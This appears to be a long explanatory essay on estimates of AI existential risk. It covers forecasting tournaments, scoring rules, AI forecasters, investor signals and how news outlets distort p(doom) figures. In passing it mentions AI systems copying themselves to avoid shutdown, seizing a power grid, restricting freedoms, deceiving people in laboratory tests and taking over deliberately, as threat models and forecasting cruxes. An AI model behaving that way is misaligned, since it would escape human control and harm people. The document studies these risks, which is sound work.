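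The 29 AI experts had a median of 3%. Two gave much lower answers than the rest, whose answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The medians of the two groups differed by a factor of about eight, which is far less than the disagreement within each group. A logarithmic chart may exaggerate some of this spread, because a person who writes one in a billion might have been just as happy with one in a million, but it doesn't exaggerate the gap between an expert who gives 0.1% and one who expects doom.

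People who ask a chatbot about the risk will see even less of this disagreement. Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, and Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus "that does not exist among humans".

An average is least useful when a group has split into two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, compared worried and sceptical people, with 22 participants in all. The sceptical group's estimate was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. If eleven people gave the first answer and eleven gave the second, their mean would be about 10% and pooling their odds would give 1.7%, though no participant believed either figure. If one more person joined, the median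 would be 0.12% or 20%, depending on which camp they agreed with.

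## Can an estimate of AI catastrophe be checked for accuracy?

No method of averaging can show a minister whether to believe the people who say 0.12% or the people who say 20%. If they were weather forecasters, she could compare their past forecasts with the weather. Researchers make such comparisons with scoring rules, which assign points to a forecast based on the stated probability and the outcome.

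### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

Suppose she believes the probability is 70% but is tempted to say 90% because it sounds more decisive. The last column of the table shows the average of the two possible scores, weighted by her own probabilities of 70% and 30%.

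| What she says | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

She does best by saying what she thinks. This holds for any credence p and any stated probability q, because the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't change p(1 − p), so she minimizes her expected penalty by setting q equal to p, which makes (q − p)² zero. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, her expected penalty would be 0.42 if she said 70% and only 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty.

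### Extinction and other rare events

Scoring a forecast of extinction gives the forecaster no incentive to be honest. She will receive a score only if humanity survives, and her Brier score will then be q², where q is the probability she gave to extinction and a lower score is better. She gets the best possible score by answering 0%, even if she thinks extinction is more likely than not.

Survival would also tell us little about who had been right. Suppose someone in 2026 finds the 0.12% and 20% estimates equally credible, and humanity is still here in 2100. Her confidence in the lower estimate should rise from 50% to only about 56%, because survival had an 80% chance even under the higher estimate.

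Researchers can usually check a forecaster's accuracy by collecting many forecasts, but this works badly for very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1 in 100 chance, another gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance, and none happens, the second looks more accurate, even though there was a 37% chance of seeing no disasters if the first was right. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, a researcher would need about 30,000 comparable cases without a disaster.

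The Brier score also changes very little with such errors. If no disaster happens, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty about 0.0001 points larger than one who said 0.01%, a difference of less than a thousandth of the average error on the Metaculus questions. If a disaster does happen, their penalties are 0.98 and 1.00. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, separates them more clearly in that case, with penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call for scoring rules that reward fine distinctions between tiny probabilities, and suggest that forecasters practise judging chances below 1% in simulated worlds.

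### Rewarding people for predicting one another

The main proposal from Karger and colleagues is reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly assign forecasters with good records to separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. The teams can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about the year 2100.

Suppose one team thinks there is a 4% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050. It can't see the other team's answer, but it knows that the other team has similar people, similar evidence and the same incentive. Its best guess is that the other team will also arrive at about 4%. If every team expects the others to study the question carefully and answer honestly, none can gain by doing otherwise.

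The teams could also score well if they all wrote 50% without thinking, or agreed on a number beforehand. Organisers therefore need rules that make collusion and careless guessing impractical. Karger and colleagues call the method a "silver standard" and want people's trust in it to depend on its results, for example on how well it predicts outcomes that people can observe.

Errors that everyone shares are a harder problem. If both teams underestimate how fast AI will improve, each will predict the other's answer well and get an excellent score.

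### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring on a large scale. Its organisers included Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the first superforecasters. Between June and October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and dozens of shorter-term quantities.

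Over the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts, then revised them through discussion in teams. The teams also wrote summaries of the main arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy on short-range questions and used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. They also offered prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The question they answered counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts from various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

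It also reports that the people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. This would favour the lower estimates if skill at predicting people were a good guide to skill at predicting the future. But superforecasters did better on this measure mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts, so they may have already known what their colleagues would say.

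The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but neither side changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would be puzzling if people weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesians, but is easier to understand if they look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they face little risk of being embarrassed by later events.

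The participants who believed most strongly in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

The pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the worried participants were right. Someone who expects the danger to come from machines far more capable than those of 2022 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's opinions are better evidence of a bias, because the organisers could check them.

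Participants who commented on the 2023 announcement gave more mundane reasons. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also recalled that his teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another thought written comments were a poor format for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

### The first accuracy results

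Participants finished forecasting at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on standard tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
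| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the other group's 8.6% has a score of 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who predicted in 2022 that superforecasters would say about 2% would have earned an excellent reciprocal score.

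The experts were not more accurate overall. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts had also expected rapid progress in green technology, which did not happen. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Expecting fast technological change in general would have made forecasts more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on the green technology ones.

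Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. But they did far better than educated members of the public, who typically scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

These results are limited evidence against the superforecasters' 0.38%, because a p(doom) depends both on how capable AI becomes and on what happens then, and a mathematics contest is evidence mainly about the first. Suppose a superforecaster had reached 0.38% by giving advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 1.9% chance of causing extinction if it arrived. If she became certain that it would arrive, her estimate would rise fivefold, to 1.9%, which is still below the experts' median. If she had already thought its arrival 90% likely, certainty would raise her estimate only from 0.38% to 0.42%. Her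 estimate would rise further if she also thought that faster progress left less time to prepare.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks. Short-range results also do little to show whether the worried or the unworried participants are more accurate, because the two groups largely agreed about the near future. The tournament's report, as quoted by a commenter on the 2023 announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between them on 45 shorter-range indicators.

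More recent forecasts show the same pattern as the four AI tests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to give superforecasters less weight on the pace of AI progress, but it doesn't show how much to trust anyone on what advanced AI will do.

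The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Searching for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with the adversarial collaboration that produced the estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Its 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts worked together to find out why they disagreed. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned expert.

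The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding or lack of effort probably does not explain the gap.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They wanted these to resolve by 2030 so that events could begin to settle the argument. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before accepting theoretical arguments about them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of further progress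 did not produce them.

Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. This is not very surprising, because if a single question about the next few years could settle the matter, the two sides would probably have disagreed less in the first place.

The sceptics and the concerned group largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

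The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have at least one of several very bad effects, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. Much of the gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore comes from the deadline of 2100 and the choice of event. A sceptic with a low p(doom) for this century may still consider AI one of the greatest dangers humanity will ever face.

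The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, about AI or anything else, more than the other group did. No event before 2030 is likely to show whether that distrust is justified.

### Finding questions that would change people's minds

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's estimate. Suppose a person's p(doom) is 2%, and there is a 10% chance that an AI system will seize control of a power grid in the next five years. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 11%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 1%. This is consistent with her present 2%, because 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. Finding out whether it happens will move her estimate by 1.8 percentage points on average.

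Suppose a more dramatic event would raise her estimate to 50%, but she gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Her estimate would move by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so whether the event happens is a poor question to watch, even though it would alarm her far more.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used a more elaborate version of this calculation to rank questions. The researchers asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters which events would greatly change their probability of extinction by AI, and which further events would matter if those happened. This gave each person a branching diagram of possible futures. The researchers turned these events into 75 precisely worded questions and asked eight superforecasters how the answer to each would change their own estimates.

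The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the highest-ranked questions was whether AI systems would take away important freedoms in some country by 2030. Examples of this included keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movements of more than 3% of residents for three months or longer.

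Even the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths while governments respond ineffectively, was only about 6% as informative as being told whether AI would cause extinction by 2100. The exact rankings are also not very reliable, because they come from eight people making quick judgements about unlikely events. But the method lets observers check whether people change their estimates as they said they would. A person who said in 2023 that a certain event would triple her p(doom) should report a higher figure if it happens. If she does not, her estimate probably did not rest on the reasons she gave.

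### Smaller harms that people can observe

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

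| Experts' median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At the end of 2030, observers will be able to tell which scenario came closer to what happened, and therefore which row applies, but not whether the figures in that row were accurate.

The panel also asked about a kind of event that people could observe many times without humanity ending. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave an even chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability by that year of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

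Superforecasters were at least as worried as experts about a serious accident, but in the 2022 tournament they were much less worried about extinction. The two results come from different people answering at different times, but the contrast suggests superforecasters doubt that serious accidents will grow into something far worse.

Tim Harford thinks that smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks". Insurers do make such inferences, for example from common floods to rare ones, but the result depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A disaster that kills 800 million people is 16 million times larger than one that kills 50. If events become ten times rarer each time the death toll grows tenfold, the larger disaster is also 16 million times less likely. If they become only about three times rarer, it is about 4,000 times less likely. A few decades of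 accidents could not show which rate is right, and a deliberate takeover by AI might not follow the same pattern as accidents.

Checking even a precise forecast can require judgement. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

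### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects risk forecasts from AI models. According to the project's page, each model searches the web every week and submits a probability with a short explanation. The published figure is the median forecast of four leading models.

In the 10 September results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models estimated the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The panel's human experts, asked without any assumption about the speed of progress, had given 0.3%, 2% and 5%. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford gave the 2050 figure as less than 5% in his October column, perhaps because a later run had changed it.

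AI has become very good at forecasting, which is the case for taking these forecasts seriously. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of forecasting skill, but the test uses questions that resolve soon. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less traditional questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first.

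AI forecasters therefore have the same gap in their records as human ones. Like the language models that answered Grace's question, they probably reflect what people have written, so their agreement with worried experts is only weak confirmation. They can answer thousands of questions, which makes it practical to track how estimates respond to news, but a test of tiny probabilities would still need thousands of observed disasters.

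### What investors' behaviour can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might show what they believe even if they never state a probability. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save and would want a higher return for doing so. If savers generally believed there was a 10% risk of extinction over ten years, that belief alone would tend to raise inflation-adjusted interest rates by about one percentage point.

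Many other things move rates by that much, including government borrowing. Expectations of an AI boom would also raise them, because people who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now. High rates could therefore reflect either fear of AI or enthusiasm about it. Low rates would suggest that investors expect neither extinction nor an enormous boom soon. Rates provide almost no evidence about the distant future, since a 3% risk spread over the rest of the century amounts to about 0.04% a year.

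Prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem with extinction as end-of-the-world bets, because nobody could collect on a ticket that pays if everyone dies. A ticket that pays $100 in 2100 if humanity survives would not reveal the risk either. It should cost about the same as a government bond that pays $100 on the same date, whether investors put the risk at 1% or at 50%, because the bond also pays only if someone is alive to receive the money. Markets can be more informative about smaller events, such as a large cyberattack.

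### Does anyone have a relevant record?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster's good record on other subjects does not make these estimates reliable. The Cosmos Institute explains that superforecasters become well calibrated by answering questions with short deadlines, similar past cases and regular feedback, and that questions about human extinction have none of these.

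The essay contrasts p(doom) with estimates made early in the Covid pandemic. Doctors could count hospital admissions and severe cases, enter the counts into a model, and compare its predictions with actual deaths. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives people in a laboratory, but they have no tested model for converting that rate into a probability of extinction.

This is a strong argument against treating a superforecaster's p(doom) as though it were as accurate as her election forecasts. Some p(doom) estimates are still worse than others, because they are internally inconsistent or rest on claims about AI progress that have already turned out to be wrong.

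A discussion on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, raises another difficulty. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to divert it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because it poses no risk unless people build it. Forecasters might imagine that companies make AI more capable without making it safer, but companies normally work on both at once. A p(doom) of 5% could therefore mean 5% with all the precautions people are likely to take, or 5% without some of them. Unless the forecaster specifies which, even a complete record of later events could not show whether the estimate was right.

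The usual reply is that governments have to act on guesses anyway. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is also guessing that the risk is too small to justify the cost. If officials state the guess as a number, other people can see it and argue with it.

The Cosmos Institute answers that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can pay for several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and require visible progress before spending more. These are sensible ways to act under uncertainty and don't require a precise p(doom). But governments still have to decide whether to spend a tenth as much on AI risk as on pandemics or ten times as much, which depends partly on how likely each disaster seems.

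The essay is more persuasive about calculations that multiply a p(doom) by the number of lives at stake, where the result depends almost entirely on the p(doom), which nobody can check. With eight billion people alive, David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% implies an expected loss of 1,600 lives, while Nate Soares's 77% implies more than six billion.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Karger gives a more modest reason for collecting estimates. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and central banks track how these expectations change. He wants a similar record for existential risks. It could show whether experts became more worried after a particular accident or law, although economists can also compare each inflation forecast with the inflation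 that followed.

Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock also argue that forecasting would be worth the effort even if it worked only one to five years ahead. They expect the most useful participants to be those who quickly revise their short-range forecasts as evidence arrives, in time for governments to make small policy changes. Forecasters can build a track record on short-range questions, but nobody could use it to tell whether the probability of extinction by 2100 is 0.38% or 3%.

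## What happens to an estimate when it is reported?

Readers can check a news story about a p(doom) figure against the words it reports, even though nobody can yet check the figure against events. Evan Hubinger's post of September 2026 makes this easy because it is only three sentences long. He agreed with Jacob Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the last sentence, he said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve this.

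### A percentage attached to "could"

Hubinger did not say what "it" referred to. He might have meant a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, or that an AI capable of doing so will exist by then. The second claim is much weaker. If there were a 10% chance that such an AI would exist, and a 25% chance that it would then kill everyone, the probability of extinction would be 2.5%.

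He almost certainly meant the first. AI researchers normally give these figures for the catastrophe itself, and someone who says there is a 10% chance that a tree "could" fall on the house usually means a 10% chance that it will. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* keeps the ambiguity by putting his "could" next to the number. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) and *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) drop the word, which probably makes his claim clearer without making it stronger.

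A translation can distort an estimate more. The Italian cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber reports Hubinger as saying that "the percentage will exceed 10% within the next decade". In that version, the risk may be low today, and he expects it to rise above 10% before 2036.

### How ten years became four

Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's was ten years away. Axios opened its story with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", then quoted Hubinger's post in full a few lines down. About an hour and a half later, Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) retold the Axios story and described all three as warning of death for everyone "before the decade is over". Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also described current staff as agreeing with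 Coxon's deadline.

The next day Fortune ran Forlini (2026) under the headline *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, which turned Coxon's deadline into a date. Within a week Shendruk had attached the same date to Hubinger's number. She quoted his post correctly but a few lines later described it as a "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". She may have picked up the date from coverage of Coxon, though her article gives no source for it. Hubinger had made the mistake easy by opening his post with "Jacob is correct here".

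The change more than doubles the estimated risk. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 is only about 4%. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance by then would give about 22% for the full ten years, if the yearly rate stayed constant. The gap could be wider for Hubinger, whose main worry is a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

650 KENI, an Alaska radio station, shortened ten years to "Soon" in its headline *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), although the summary beneath it kept both the number and the decade. By contrast, The Rundown AI reported in *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's. Although its writers worked from other outlets' stories and so were further from the post than Axios was, they described it more accurately.

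### Whose opinion, and about which AI?

A reader who doesn't know that Hubinger considers today's models low-risk may think he is afraid of the chatbot on her phone.

According to Red Hot Cyber, he made this point in a later post, so the earliest stories may have been published before it appeared. Ten months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written under his username, evhub (2025), he had already called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he was still very worried about the future, so the later post was not a retreat under pressure.

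Three other outlets are useful to compare with those above. The technology site The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), the San Francisco site SFist published *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), and TMTPost published a short Chinese news item, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*.

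| Outlet | Deadline in its own words | Shows that the estimate is personal | Low risk of current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | "this decade" | In the quotation | No |
| Raw Story | "before the decade is over" | Yes | No |
| The Next Web | "within a decade" | Yes, "not a company forecast" | No |
| Maxwell | "Within 10 Years" | In the quotation | Yes |
| The Rundown AI | "over the next decade" | Yes | Yes |
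| TMTPost | Next ten years | Yes | Yes |

All six outlets showed that the number was Hubinger's own opinion, at least by quoting him. Journalists misreported the deadline where they summarised several people's views in one sentence. Six outlets are too few to show how common such problems were.

Some stories added things Hubinger had not written. Maxwell's opening gives a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone "without proper safeguards", which makes the figure a conditional probability. If there were an even chance of safeguards that removed the danger, a 10% risk without them would mean only a 5% risk overall. Maxwell's headline also drops "more than", which turns a lower limit into an estimate.

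The Next Web reported the number carefully, but in the next sentence it turned Hubinger's "not clearly on track" into a statement that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding" a plan. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* made the same sentence more reassuring. Hubinger had conceded that the company was trying its best before saying that it had no plan. In the opening of the Tom's Hardware story, he warns of the danger "but reassured the public" that the company is trying its best.

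Journalists also softened the warnings. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, left out Hubinger's name and number and mentioned only that two current employees had agreed with Coxon. Coxon's claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone became a claim that some of them believe it could "threaten human life". Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, a phrase that also covers a one-in-a-billion chance.

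### Five per cent of what?

Survey results can be misreported in more ways, because a figure such as 5% can be either a probability or a share of people. The median answer in Katja Grace's 2023 survey was a probability of 5%, but at least one report stated that only around 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction.

The median doesn't show how many people saw a high chance, and that share depends on what counts as high. About 47% of those who answered the main version gave 10% or more, and roughly 5% gave 70% or more. The sentence is therefore about right if "high" means at least 70%, but only by coincidence. Most readers would infer from it that 95% of researchers are not much worried.

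*New Scientist* kept the 5% as a probability. Its January 2024 headline was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". But the scientists had not agreed on this number, and the question they answered covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

Critics of p(doom) misread the survey too. Shendruk argues that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's, and quotes Grace and her colleagues' warning that experts "have been observed to perform poorly" at forecasting. The warning doesn't compare experts with the public, and educated members of the public did far worse than experts on the short-range questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

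### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known claim from Grace's surveys comes from the 2022 round. In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, presented a slide in their talk *The AI Dilemma* claiming that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because we cannot control AI. Later that month, in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

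Harris and Raskin took their figure from the version of the extinction question about loss of control. Its median answer was 10%, so half of the people who answered it did give 10% or more. The version about AI advances in general had a median of 5%. Their slide also left out the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which the essay restored in brackets.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in April 2023 that only 162 people had answered this version, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people. The essay had mentioned over 700 researchers because 738 took part in the whole survey. Most of the others were never asked this version, since Grace's team showed each version to only some of the participants.

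A sample of 162 is large enough for a rough estimate if its members are typical, though sampling error alone means the true share could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. Only 17% of the researchers Grace contacted took part, which is a more serious problem. If those who took part were unusually worried, a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias.

Grace and her colleagues have since answered the first objection with the larger 2023 survey, in which 51% of those who saw the same version of the question gave at least 10%. On the second, they point out that they compared people who did and did not reply and found little sign of a large bias. The 2022 survey also asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and Harris and Raskin could have reported both that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and that 25% gave it no chance at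 all.

The claim is therefore more accurate than its critics suggested, provided that it refers only to the people who answered and includes disempowerment. The comparison with a plane is weaker. A passenger will know within hours whether the plane has crashed, whereas the survey question had no deadline. Most of the respondents also had not built the systems that people fear, since Grace chose them for having published at leading conferences.

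### Changes that recur

Five changes appear again and again in these cases. The table sets an original beside a retelling for each.

| Change | Original | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| A lost deadline | Hubinger's "within the next decade" | "Soon", in 650 KENI's headline |
| A lost condition | Hubinger's concern is self-improving superintelligence | Gold writes only that "AI kills all humans" |
| Disempowerment turned into extinction | "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Harris and Raskin's slide, which mentions only extinction |
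| A personal view turned into a finding | "I personally think" | A Fox Business page title in which an official "admits" the risk is above 10% |
| One outlier standing for a field | Nine in ten surveyed researchers answered between 0% and 70% | Scribner's list of estimates, which opens with 99.99% |

A journalist can copy every number correctly and still change the event being estimated. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Scribner reports his estimate as a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is close. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10 to 25%. This makes it appear that he estimated the probability of human extinction, which he had not done.

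Where a figure is placed can have the same effect. Scribner's article has a heading about how AI would "kill us all", and the chart under it shows expert estimates for catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. The figures come from the survey by Alexander Saeri and colleagues, in which $100 billion of financial losses counted as catastrophic. The chart labels them correctly, but a hurried reader could think that experts see a one in five chance of extinction within four years.

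The choice of verb can make a personal view sound like a finding. People can "admit" or "acknowledge" only what is true, so "admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent" presents Hubinger's opinion as a fact he had been hiding. The page title also calls him a "senior Anthropic official", and The Next Web calls him an executive. Shendruk recalls that in 2023 the New York Times described p(doom) as a "morbid new statistic", although nobody had measured anything. Gold goes further and argues that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title implies expertise and evidence however carefully people report it. If he is right, more careful reporting would solve only part of the problem.

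An outlier has the most influence when it comes first or stands alone. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% is far higher than those of nearly all of Grace's respondents. Scribner follows it with Yann LeCun's much lower assessment and calls the estimates scattered, so anyone who reads the whole list will get a fair impression. A week later, Brown (2026) introduced the subject in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* by attributing the warning to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". The headline's "some researchers" is more accurate.

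No systematic study appears to have measured how often the news media alter p(doom) figures, so nobody can say which of these changes is the most common, or whether exaggeration is more frequent than softening. A 2014 study of health news by Petroc Sumner and colleagues shows how this could be measured. It compared 462 university press releases with the scientific papers behind them and the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated what an animal study meant for humans, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not. Most of the exaggeration began before journalists were involved. Researchers could code stories about p(doom) in the same way, and could also check how much of the confusion was already in the speaker's own words.

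### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot such questions instead of reading the news. In Kauk's study, which suggests what they would hear, 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the main question from Grace's survey. The models came from 33 developers, but their answers varied only a fifth as much as those of the researchers Grace surveyed.

Such close agreement could easily mislead someone who compares chatbots. Ten of them would probably give her similar answers, and she might conclude that the matter was fairly settled, even though in a group of ten of Grace's respondents there is about a 40% chance that at least one would say 70% or more.

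The models' 10% also differs from both the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%. It may come from the "half of AI researchers" claim or the lower end of Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%, or it may reflect a tendency to give round numbers. Kauk's data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, which fits his view that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

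People who pay for more expensive models also tend to hear higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so this might reflect a better understanding of the risk, but price is only a rough guide to capability. Models released since March 2026 agree with one another more closely than earlier ones did. Kauk suggests that this may be because they share more training data, including published estimates. As people publish more text written with the help of chatbots, later models may learn the 10% figure partly from earlier models.

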